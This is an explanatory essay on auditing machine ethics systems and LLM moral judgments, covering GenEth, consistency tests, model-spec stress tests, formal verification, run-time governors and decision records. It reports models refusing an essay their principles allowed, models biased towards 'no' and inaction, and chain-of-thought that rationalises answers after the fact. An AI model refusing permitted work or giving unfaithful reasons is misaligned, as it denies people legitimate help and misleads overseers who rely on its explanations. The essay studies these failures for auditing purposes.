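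Detecting a contradiction doesn't show which verdict to change. An official at Ruth's benefits office might penalise her and excuse another parent whose file looked the same. The official could then admit a mistake, or keep both decisions by adding a feature such as "attitude on the telephone" to distinguish the cases. GenEth would accept either answer, so someone should check whether each new feature would have seemed relevant before the contradiction appeared.

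### A new case that the principle gets wrong

The following invented case is not one of the Andersons' six. A person steps into the road, and the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid them. If the car took control, it would stay in the lane and hit the person, so hardly anyone would want it to take over. On the Andersons' scales, taking control scores (−1, 1, −1, 0, −2) and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−2, 2, −2, 0, −4).

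Taking control nevertheless meets the lane clause, because the lane difference is 2 and the clause sets no limit on harm. Leaving the driver in control has the reverse differences, (2, −2, 2, 0, 4), and meets both the collision clause and the harm clause. Each action therefore counts as preferable to the other, and GenEth treats them as tied. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) says that a system may choose any of the actions that tie for best, so the principle would not stop the car from steering back towards the person.

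The tie would remain even if collision were scored 0 here, as the Andersons scored it in their own case of a person ahead. Taking control would still meet the lane clause, and leaving the driver in control would still meet the harm clause.

The learning step worked as designed. The only case that shaped the lane clause was the drifting driver on a clear road, where nobody was in danger, so nothing in that case required the clause to limit harm.

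Ties are also very common under this principle. The scales used in the six cases allow 18,225 rows of differences. In 5,230 of them exactly one action counts as preferable, and in the other 12,995 (71%) both do. Many of these rows would never occur on a road, so the car wouldn't necessarily face a tie 71% of the time. But even without an answer key, a computer can quickly list all the ties, and an auditor can pick out those in which one action does much more harm than the other.

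### Repairing the lane clause

The first step is to enter the new case, with leaving the driver in control as the better action. GenEth must then exclude the wrong ordering, (−2, 2, −2, 0, −4), which it can do with a bound on harm in the lane clause. Harm differences can go down to −4, so the smallest sufficient bound is −3, and the clause becomes "lane at least 1 and harm at least −3". The drifting driver case still passes because its harm difference is 0. Raising the clause's autonomy bound instead would exclude that case too, since it has the same autonomy difference of −2 as the wrong ordering. The other five cases come out as before because none of them relied on the lane clause.

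Suppose the car is moving slowly enough that it would injure the person but probably not kill them. The harm scores are −1 and 1, and subtracting the scores for not taking control from those for taking control gives (−2, 2, −2, 0, −2). Since −2 is above −3, taking control passes the repaired clause and the tie returns. The repair therefore protects the person in the road only from the worst harm.

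The same thing happened in the Andersons' own sequence. After the first four cases, the principle contained a harm bound of −3, which was just strict enough to give the right answer in the bale-of-hay case. In the case of a driver approaching a person without braking, leaving the driver in control has a harm difference of −2, so it met the bound. Taking control met none of the principle's clauses. The four-case principle would therefore have let the driver hit the person. The six-case principle has a stricter bound of −1.

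Whoever repairs a clause should therefore also ask the ethicists about neighbouring cases, which here have harm differences of −3, −2 and −1 and are otherwise identical. If the ethicists would never accept additional harm to a person to stay in lane, the bound should be 0. They may accept some, because a firm correction that jolts a passenger could still be better than letting a driver wander across the road. The bound should then be set where their answers change.

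The other clauses may have the same omission. Suppose the driver is about to hit a bale of hay, and taking control would steer the car around the bale and into a pedestrian. If the values for taking control minus those for not taking control are (2, −2, −2, 0, −4), taking control satisfies the collision clause, which also has no bound on harm. Leaving the driver in control satisfies the lane and harm clauses, so the two actions tie. Repairing the lane clause doesn't remove this tie. In the full list, the one-step repair removes only 900 of the 12,995 ties.

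### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth with the Ethical Turing Test. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Five ethicists gave 140 answers in total, and 123 (88%) agreed with GenEth's. The Andersons set no pass mark beyond a "significant number" of matches.

That figure probably overstates the program's performance. Seventeen of the questions, about 60%, were cases GenEth had learned from, and it reproduces those verdicts by design. Agreement on those questions shows that another ethicist shares the verdict, but not that the rule works on new cases. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with GenEth on every question. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The other four disagreed with the program on three, three,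 four and seven questions.

The Andersons reply that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the system on every question, which they take as a sign of consensus. All five agreed with it on 17 questions. The other 11 drew 17 disagreements, with at most two on each, so six questions had two dissenters and five had one. But the project's own ethicist never dissented, so on the six questions with two dissenters, the four outside ethicists split evenly and the project's ethicist made the majority.

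This is awkward for the Andersons, who believe machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. They point out that the most contested questions concerned patients who refuse treatment, where they think people are less likely to use such a system. If most of the even splits were there, the results for the other three areas are more reassuring than the total.

The test could not have exposed the fault in the lane clause. Eight questions were about driving, and six of those were the training cases. The two new ones described a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit and a lone driver braking for a bale of hay. Both closely resemble training cases, and neither involves a conflict between staying in lane and someone's safety.

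The Andersons expected that rewording the questions to emphasize the ethical features more would improve the score. Rewording might well remove some misunderstandings, but ethicists who read a question built around the program's own features are also less likely to notice a feature that the program lacks. Kilov and colleagues had a similar reason for hiding the relevant features of their new scenarios among irrelevant details.

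Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that tests of this kind are not enough to evaluate a system's behaviour. They propose verifying systems that are designed for transparency and explicitly represent how norms lead to a decision. GenEth's principle is explicit, so an evaluator can read it as well as test it. Anyone who reads the lane clause and looks for the worst thing it would permit will soon think of a person in the road, a case that did not come up in the test with 28 questions and five ethicists.

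### What experts catch when they read the rules

Several newer projects ask experts to review written rules. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), experts in logic, software engineering and the ethics of autonomous systems read the rules for a care robot. They generally agreed with the principles assigned to each rule but found some missing. One reviewer noticed that the situation involved two people and that a principle might apply to either or both. A score based only on agreement with the robot's final decisions could easily have missed such an omission.

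Experts are worse at seeing how rules interact. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, studied nine systems, including care robots and a hospital triage system. Teams that included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist wrote 233 rules, then met to review and agree on them. Afterwards the researchers ran the rules through a program that searches for logical faults. It found no rule that conflicted with the others in every situation, probably because the teams had already removed any such rules. But it found eight redundant rules and 20 conflicts that arise only in particular circumstances, each involving two or three rules.

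Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe two conflicting rules for a care robot. One requires the robot to call the emergency services when the smoke alarm sounds. The other forbids it to call them for a person lying on the floor who hasn't consented. Each rule looks sensible by itself, and they conflict only if there is smoke while someone on the floor is refusing help. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a conflict that depends on timing. A patient's new consent settings take effect while a robot is tracking the patient's vital signs outdoors. The robot must stop tracking to respect the new settings but must continue to finish the monitoring, so its controller gets stuck.

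The 2024 figures may understate what reviewers miss when they start from scratch, because Feng and colleagues worked partly with existing systems whose designers had already fixed many problems. However, the people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper. They did not develop the program that checked the rules, but they helped decide which of its findings were real.

Another way to help experts is to show them what their rules do. *Principles2Plan* (2025) has a language model draft ethical rules for a robot's plan. People then correct and rank the drafts, and the software displays the resulting plan beside one made without the rules. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) had 22 mental health and legal experts work in small groups to write policies for language models. The experts could immediately try a draft on a realistic scenario, read the model's reply and change the wording.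 They produced more new ideas with this tool than with a simpler one, including ideas about when a model should defer to a human professional. Unlike GenEth, a language model may misinterpret a vague policy, and a good reply in one scenario doesn't guarantee a good one in the next.

None of these methods reliably finds a consideration that no one involved has thought of. Feng and colleagues found 38 undesirable situations that the agreed rules failed to prevent, at least one in every system, but the program could only check for situations that someone had already described as undesirable. GenEth requests a missing feature only when verdicts conflict with one another or with the listed duties. If every ethicist overlooks the same feature, their verdicts may agree perfectly and the Ethical Turing Test will record a success. If irrelevant wording sways them all in the same direction, GenEth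 will learn that bias too.

A panel scoring Ruth's missed appointment might list her son's illness, the hardship of losing the money and whether she gave notice, but not whether she had any credit left on her phone. A claimant who has run out of credit before payday might think of that immediately.

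## Testing for inconsistency when no answer is agreed

An auditor can find some errors without knowing the right answer by running a consistency check, which compares a system's answers with one another. Suppose the benefits office submits Ruth's file twice, once with her real street name and once with an invented one, and the software stops her payment the first time and excuses her the second. People may disagree about whether a mother who was at the hospital and didn't phone deserves a penalty, but hardly anyone thinks the answer depends on her street. So at least one of the two decisions is wrong.

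### Why a contradiction proves an error

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) sets out this argument formally and applies it to legal decisions. If two cases, x₁ and x₂, are related in some way P, then their right answers, whatever they are, must be related in some way Q. In Ruth's test, P is "the files differ only in the street name" and Q is "the answers are the same". The system's answers, f(x₁) and f(x₂), don't satisfy Q, so at least one is wrong, though the proof doesn't show which.

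Software engineers already used this method, which they call metamorphic testing, and Christakis and others had run a similar legal experiment on simpler programs. Fluri and colleagues extended the method to language models and to questions whose right answers nobody can look up.

The argument assumes that each case has a right answer. If the law lets an official choose any reduction between 5% and 10%, then 6% for one claimant and 8% for another in the same circumstances are both lawful. The difference may be unfair, but it doesn't prove that either reduction, taken alone, was wrong.

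### Counting the errors

Suppose the auditor makes 200 pairs of files, using each file only once, and the software gives different answers for the two files in 30 of the pairs. If the changed detail is irrelevant, each of those 30 pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 30 of the 400 answers (7.5%) are wrong.

The true number may be much higher. If the software can only answer "penalise" or "excuse", each contradictory pair contains exactly one error and each of the other 170 pairs contains none or two, so the total could be anywhere from 30 to 370.

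The minimum of 30 also depends on no answer belonging to more than one pair. If the auditor compared one original file with 30 altered versions and the software answered all 30 differently from the original, a single wrong answer to the original could explain every contradiction. Someone should also read the contradictory pairs to check whether the changed detail matters. If it does in six of them, the minimum falls to 24.

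Language models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so the auditor should submit some unchanged files twice. If 12 of 200 unchanged files get two different answers, perhaps 12 of the 30 contradictions are unrelated to the changed detail. Those 12 are still errors, because identical files have the same right answer, but making the software ignore street names wouldn't remove them.

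### Ordering cases by severity

A longer criminal record should not make bail easier to get. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide bail for 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records. For each suspect they created ten altered records that were clearly better or worse, for example by changing a minor offence to a serious one or adding earlier crimes. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Each original record was compared with several altered ones, so the rate per comparison was probably lower. Fluri and colleagues think the model did fairly well because the records contained only a few facts, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule.

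Testers can also apply a severity test to administrative software, by checking that a claimant who missed three appointments does not receive a lighter penalty than an otherwise identical claimant who missed one. But software that makes every penalty a week too long will still pass this test. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025), which concerns tax software, warns that comparing cases two at a time may miss such systematic errors, and proposes checking broader patterns. For example, comparing several incomes could reveal that tax rises too steeply, even though people with higher incomes always pay more.

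### Rewording the case

In a second experiment, Fluri and colleagues tested a small language model trained to predict whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. They reworded facts in 500 cases and checked that each rewording kept the original meaning. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions and only 7% of its "violation" predictions. An auditor who rewords sentences at random may therefore miss most of these inconsistencies, though finding the most important fact requires access to the model's inner workings.

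Newer models' verdicts are fairly stable under small edits. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assigned fault in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail altered 7.5% of the verdicts. But the models also gave a different verdict on 4–13% of disputes when given the same text again, so the edits themselves may have had almost no effect.

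Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a reader can trust a neutral account more than one written by a party to the dispute. A benefits office should still care about the effect of point of view if some claimants write their own statements and clerks summarise what others say.

The verdicts depended most on how the researchers asked for them. When they changed whether the explanation came before the verdict or where the instructions appeared, only 67.6% of verdicts stayed the same. Verdicts on everyday disputes are probably more stable than this, because the sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including "no one at fault", which was the most likely to change.

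### Adding an irrelevant detail

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional stories before moral questions. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, while an unpleasant one might describe a foul smell. The researchers left out events such as a death in the family, which could excuse someone from their usual duties.

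The study's best-known result comes from clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The probability that Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, would choose the moral action fell by an average of over 30% after an unpleasant story, compared with no story. Compared with a neutral story, the largest fall in any model was a little over 10%, so much of the effect on Llama probably came from adding any text at all. The much larger GPT-4.1 showed no significant change when it judged other people's behaviour.

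Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made some of them more sensitive to it. Letting a model reason before answering reduced this sensitivity. The reasoning of one small model, Qwen3-4B, addressed what someone in a bad mood would be likely to do, which is a different question from what the person ought to do. This may explain why the context changed the answers, and it means that a changed answer need not reflect a changed moral judgment.

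*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) wrote the emotion into the situation being judged. Positive emotions made seven models more approving, and negative emotions made them less approving. These shifts reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts and were smaller in more capable models. However, some of the reversals may be defensible, because emotions can be morally relevant. For example, many people would think worse of a manager who enjoyed dismissing an employee than of one who regretted it.

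### Reversing the question or the evidence

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of a reversed question. You are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call instead of helping. Answering "no" to both rejects the only two options.

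In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, and compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were biased towards answering "no", and they preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. In everyday dilemmas, the human participants showed neither bias, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. A bias towards "no" could protect Ruth if the office asked "Should her payment stop?" and harm her if it asked "Should her payment continue?"

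A model can pass this test and still be biased. Suppose it leans towards the word "no" and equally towards whichever option comes first. If "yes" always comes first, the two biases cancel out. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) therefore varied the question, the order of the options and their labels separately, running 1.35 million trials across 20 dilemmas and ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The largest yes-no biases came almost entirely from wording and position. But several of the newest models passed the simple reversal and still favoured a particular verdict however the options were worded or arranged. Huang also let models state their decisions in free text and had a second model record the verdict. Two families of recording models agreed 99.3% of the time, so an office could avoid much of the problem by accepting free-text answers instead of one-word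 ones.

Zhu and Lazar count the studies by Shaw's and Cheung's teams among those that exaggerate the weakness of models' moral reasoning. But their own experiments concern marking schemes and don't test emotional stories or reversed questions.

The order of the evidence can also affect a judgment. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) asked two GPT models to rate the probability of guilt in six real Polish criminal cases on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared the ratings with earlier results from people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. GPT-4o's average rating was 4.77 when the incriminating evidence came last and 3.54 when it came first. The averages were 5.38 and 4.54 for people, and 5.02 and 4.79 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's difference of 0.23 would probably change few verdicts, but it grew to 0.60 when the model also had to give a rating halfway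 through. Telling the models to act as legal experts or to reason carefully did not reliably remove the effect.

### Translating answers into logic

Contradictions are harder to find between long answers than between verdicts. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) translated answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. If one answer makes an action obligatory and another permits leaving it undone, their formulas contradict each other.

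The researchers wrote four dilemmas and asked about each in nine ways, with three questions for each of three ethical theories: duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Three small open models answered all 36 prompts. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers, and the researchers compared the three answers in each set in pairs.

The headline contradiction rate of 78% is seven pairs out of nine. It comes from the duty-based questions about a single dilemma, whether to lie to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. Across the full results, 19 of 108 pairs are contradictory, or about 18%. The pairs also overlap, so even if all 19 contradictions are genuine, they prove only that at least 13 of the 108 answers are wrong.

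The questions differed in more than wording. One began with the claim that lying to the mother breaks a universal duty, and another with the claim that telling her the truth puts a rule above protecting her. Both ended with "Is this morally correct?", so "this" meant lying in the first question and telling the truth in the second. The utilitarian questions about library funding also included different facts. In one, money for small rural branches would do far more good than money for city ones. In another, an even split would reduce total library use. Utilitarians judge actions by their consequences, so they should take such claims into account.

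The translation also created contradictions. One answer about the libraries was that funding the smaller branches is "morally correct", which the translation turned into an obligation. Another was that favouring the busy branches might be justifiable. Both options can be permissible, so the answers contradict each other only if "correct" means "required".

In the mother's case, one answer said that whether the choice is right depends on motivations and consequences. Another said it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long term. The translations were:

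M ↔ B

M ↔ O(W ∧ E)

M stands for the choice being morally correct, B for a decision based on motivations and consequences, and O(W ∧ E) for an obligation to weigh honesty against harm and consider long-term effects. The double arrow means "if and only if", which is much stronger than "depends on". Even so, the formulas don't contradict each other, because both are true whenever M, B and O(W ∧ E) are all true. Nokhiz and colleagues conclude only that the statements "do not completely align", yet they present this as an example of inconsistency.

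As a simple control, two teams could translate each answer independently. Any contradiction between their translations of the same answer must come from the translation. Without such a control, the 18% is poor evidence of how often the models contradicted themselves.

### Testing the written principles

A system may give conflicting answers because its instructions conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in the documents that AI companies write to govern their models' behaviour. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants to promise the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut costs by 50%.

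Twelve models answered, and another model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured either value. The standard deviation of the ratings measured disagreement. The idea is that models trained on clear principles should answer alike, so disagreement points to passages in the principles that need work. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

Zhang and colleagues then used three models to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published principles. All five failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. When five very different answers all break the principles, perhaps no answer could follow them. For example, under the principles, models should assume that users have good intentions but also avoid helping with harm. A model may be unable to do both when a user requests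 risky information that has a legitimate research use.

Other disagreements exposed gaps in the principles. In one case, a user in danger asked how to build self-defence tools. All five models refused to explain how to make a gun and all passed, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The principles did not say whether suggesting them made an answer better. In another case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the answer because it said nothing false, while another failed it for leaving out established science.

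The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two markers) of 0.42. The 9.7% also includes answers whose compliance they found ambiguous, so it is more useful for choosing passages for human review than for counting faults. *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise describes these stress tests as useful for finding principles too vague to settle a trade-off. A benefits office could give the same files and guidance to several officials, then send the files they disagree on to whoever wrote the guidance.

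This method can miss faults that the models share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the principles include an instruction to present views from across the spectrum. Whether or not the refusal was wise, it conflicted with that instruction, and a search for disagreement between the models would have missed it.

### Consistently wrong answers

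Software that stops every claimant's payment is consistent. It will pass any test in which the answer should stay the same, and it will also pass the severity test, since nobody with a worse record gets a lighter penalty. So the auditor also needs pairs of files that should receive different answers, such as two that differ only in whether the claimant attended. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines both kinds of test for models that mark other models' work. But the two together would still miss the error in the program that counts Ruth's fourteen days from posting, if it makes the same mistake for everyone.

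Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy in practice too. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) had 11 models answer 10,000 moral questions, each reworded five ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more consistent than the stronger GPT-4. The researchers also used two sets of questions with known answers, and found that accuracy and consistency were separate problems.

Removing one kind of contradiction does not necessarily remove others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question about the future together with its opposite. The share of questions with large contradictions between the answers to these two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share with large contradictions between answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

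Forcing consistency can also spread a mistake. Suppose the software excuses Ruth but penalises another parent whose child was in hospital. The office could remove the contradiction by penalising Ruth as well. If excusing her was right, the office would then have made two wrong decisions instead of one, and a new rule based on them would penalise every parent in the same position. Before changing either decision, someone has to work out whether a child's stay in hospital is a good reason to miss an appointment.

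## Proving compliance, checking each decision and keeping records

Tests cover only the cases somebody runs. Even if Ruth's benefits office tests a million files, in an untested situation its software may still stop a payment without any consideration of hardship. When a rule is precise enough, the office can try to prove that the software always obeys it. The office can also have a second program check each decision before it takes effect, and keep records for anyone who questions the decision later.

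### How model checking works

A model checker is a program that checks every situation a system can reach against a formal rule. An engineer first describes the system as a set of states and the steps between them. In a simple model of Ruth's case, the software records an absence and sends a letter, and then either her reply arrives or the deadline passes. If she replies, an official considers her reason and her hardship before the software continues or stops the payment.

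The engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, which has symbols for words such as "always" and "eventually":

□(stopped → considered)

The square means "always" and the arrow means "if … then". At every moment, if the payment has stopped, someone must already have considered hardship.

The checker follows every possible path from the first state. If the program goes straight to the penalty when no reply arrives, the checker prints the path that breaks the rule: absence recorded, letter sent, deadline passed, payment stopped. Testers who always entered a reply would have missed this fault. If no path breaks the rule, the check proves that the model satisfies it.

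Verification checks software against a rule, but the rule itself can still be wrong. A model checker could easily have found the step that Australia's software skipped, but only if someone had first written the 2022 amendment as a rule. Otherwise the department might well have proved that the software complied with the old law.

Proof is also difficult because the number of possible cases grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow about a million combinations, and forty allow about a trillion. Engineers therefore leave details out of the model, and the proof doesn't cover faults in those details.

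### Proving that an aircraft picks the least bad plan

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applies model checking to Ethan, a program that makes ethical choices between plans for an unmanned aircraft in exceptional circumstances. A separate planning system proposes the plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people" or the Rules of the Air. Ethan chooses using an ethical policy for the situation, which ranks plans by the principles they violate.

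Suppose the engine fails and the planner offers two places to land. Reaching the runway would break a Rule of the Air, and landing in a car park might kill someone. If the policy ranks hitting people as worse, Ethan should choose the runway.

The main property that the model checker proved in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) is that Ethan selects a plan that violates a principle only if every other available plan is worse. The proof covers only the program that chooses between plans, which is much simpler than the planner, so the planner can use learning or other techniques that are hard to verify.

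The proof depends on several assumptions. Ethan chooses the most ethical plan only "to the best of its beliefs", so the planner's labels have to be right. It also chooses only among available plans, so if the planner never suggests an empty field nearby, Ethan can satisfy the property and still land on the runway. The researchers assumed that earlier testing or verification had already dealt with behaviour in normal circumstances. They also took the ranking as given, so the same proof could succeed for a policy that put the aircraft's safety above a pedestrian's.

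Asking the people affected to supply the ranking doesn't fully solve that last problem. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that collecting stakeholders' values is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct. They want researchers to work out more systematically which properties the system should have.

Engineers may also need to change a system before they can verify it. Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Lab built robots that simulate the results of their possible actions, including how nearby people will probably move. Each robot scores its possible actions by how close they bring people and the robot to danger and how close they bring the robot to its goal, then chooses the action with the highest weighted total. To verify this design, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, replaced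 the totals with logical rules that compare how severe each outcome is and whether a human or a robot suffers it. The two methods can choose different actions, because enough progress towards the goal may outweigh a slight danger to a person in a weighted total, but never under a rule that puts people first. A proof about the rules therefore doesn't cover a robot that still uses the totals.

### Proofs about learned systems

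Engineers can't read a ranking from a trained neural network, but some tools can prove how the network will respond to a whole range of inputs. In principle, a benefits office could use such a tool to prove that changing a claimant's street never changes the network's answer. The proof would cover every possible file, not just the 200 pairs in a consistency check.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the main obstacles. The methods are hard to apply to large systems and can express only a limited range of properties. For example, it is easy to state "ignore the street" in terms of inputs and outputs, but hard to state "give hardship enough weight" that way. For systems that learn by trial and error, engineers also struggle to build a simplified model of the environment that is both correct and useful.

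Some researchers have nevertheless applied formal logic to ethical requirements. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Priya and Rao used a logic of obligation and time, with an automated theorem prover, to evaluate a loan-prediction system and COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Ghosh and Smith classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and run a model checker on a simplified version of the system, so their results depend on how closely that version matches the real system. *Formal Raising* itself proposes checking ethical properties throughout a system's development. This could reveal a fault earlier, but each proof would apply only to the version checked, and further training could reintroduce the fault.

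*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends a more modest approach that combines learning with fixed rules. The learned part handles concepts that are hard to define, and formal methods enforce the constraints that nobody may break. For example, a language model might estimate hardship from Ruth's letter, while ordinary code counts her fourteen days. The office could then prove that the deadline is correct, but not that the hardship estimate is.

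### The ethical governor

A run-time check tests each proposed decision before it takes effect, so the check can be used even when nobody can verify the program that made the proposal. An early example is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons and described in 2009. The governor sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out.

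The governor turns sensor data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compares them with written constraints. Each constraint is a prohibition or an obligation and includes a description of its legal source. The governor applies them in this order:

1. It checks that the system has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
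3. It checks the obligations. At least one must require force, because the absence of a prohibition isn't enough.
4. It searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that is likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

The program applies the prohibitions before the search, so a valuable target cannot outweigh them. If it treated a prohibition as another penalty to weigh during the search, a sufficiently important target might justify destroying a landmark.

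After a veto, the robot resumes its mission without firing. The governor reports the constraints that blocked the attack, so the planning program or a human commander can choose an alternative. Arkin also told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for review after the action. He hoped this would discourage soldiers from attacking illegally.

Not firing is an obvious default for a weapon, but a benefits office has to choose a default for each kind of decision. If a check blocks a penalty, Ruth's payment can continue. But if it blocks a new award, the claimant gets nothing until someone reviews the case, so the office also needs a deadline for that review.

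A veto cannot correct a failure to act. If the software never proposes paying Ruth, the check has nothing to block. Dennis and Fisher therefore argue that ethical programs should also be able to suggest actions. They cite a later governor by Shim and Arkin, which monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. It intervenes with words or gestures only when it detects a problem, such as raised voices. An equivalent program in a benefits office would search for claims that have waited too long.

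### Errors that pass both the proof and the check

In the aircraft example, the planner might now offer the runway and a field. Using the runway still breaks a Rule of the Air, and the planner has labelled the field as violating nothing. A model checker has proved that the agent always chooses the plan with the least serious label. A run-time check also blocks any plan labelled as hitting a person if a safer one is available.

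| What has gone wrong | What is in the field | Label on the field | Proof | Run-time check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Grass | No violation | Holds | Passes | Safe landing |
| The camera misses a walker | A person | No violation | Holds | Passes | The aircraft hits the walker |
| The policy doesn't mention power supplies | A hospital's power line | No violation | Holds | Passes | The hospital loses power |

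The agent chooses the field every time, which is the right choice given the labels. The run-time check misses the walker because it uses the same label as the agent. A check with its own camera might have detected them. Similarly, the benefits office could catch the adviser's misplaced tick by comparing it with the building's entry log, but not by rereading the tick.

Research on these programs has rarely tested how they establish the facts. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies either gather evidence in very simple ways or supply the facts in advance. Arkin's team openly assumed that the weapon could identify its targets accurately.

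A second camera doesn't help with the hospital, since no rule mentions its power line. Someone has to think of that danger and add it to the policy and the planner's labels.

The wording of a constraint also determines what happens when information is missing. "Do not stop the payment if the claimant's child is in hospital" allows the payment to be stopped when nobody has filled in the hospital field, whereas "Stop the payment only after someone has asked about illness in the family" keeps it going until someone asks. The second wording causes more delays, but it is usually better when the decision could leave someone unable to pay their rent.

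The run-time check is still needed even though it uses the same rules as the proof. If a programmer changes the software next month, the proof will still be about the old version, but the check will test whatever the new version proposes. The office should place the check as late in the process as possible. For example, a check on the instruction sent to the bank could detect that the payment module is about to stop a payment that the decision only reduced by a tenth.

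### What a record must hold

Someone who reviews Ruth's March decision in June needs to know what the software knew in March, even if a clerk has corrected her file since. The record should therefore contain the following:

| What to keep | What Ruth's reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The inputs as the software received them, with their times and sources | Whether the file showed an absence, and who entered it |
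| The version of the rules, the program and any language model | How the software counted the deadline at the time |
| The options considered, including those that a check vetoed | Whether the software ever considered a smaller penalty |
| The reasons given | Which facts and legal grounds the office relied on |
| Any human change, with the original recommendation, the official's name, the time and the explanation | Whether the software or the official chose four weeks |
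| The action carried out | Whether the bank transfer matched the decision |

For a program with fixed rules, the reviewer can check the record by running the old inputs through the old version. If the answer differs from the original, something is missing from the record. This check doesn't work reliably for language models, which sometimes give different answers to the same text. The office should therefore save the model's original answer along with the full instructions and settings.

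In 2017, Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a device for this purpose called an ethical black box. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could work out why an accident happened. Errors in benefits decisions are harder to notice than crashes. A claimant may never learn that the office miscounted a deadline, so somebody has to examine the records without waiting for an obvious failure. The records also contain private information, such as where Ruth's son was treated, so the office has to restrict access without deleting anything she might need for an appeal.

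IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lets designers specify how transparent a system should be. It defines separate levels of transparency for different groups, including users, accident investigators and lawyers. This makes sense because Ruth needs an explanation she can understand, while an investigator needs the full log. But even a highly transparent system can make wrong decisions. For example, a program could publish its full deadline calculation and still count from the wrong day.

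### Whether a language model's reasons are good evidence

The reasons are the hardest part of the record to interpret. GenEth can explain a choice by citing the clause that produced it, but a language model's explanation is itself generated text and may leave out what determined the answer.

One way to expose after-the-fact rationalisation is to ask a model a question and its reverse, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers "yes" to both and argues fluently for each answer has probably invented at least one of the arguments to fit. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports rates of such rationalisation from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning. The low rates are encouraging, but they include only the cases this kind of test can detect.

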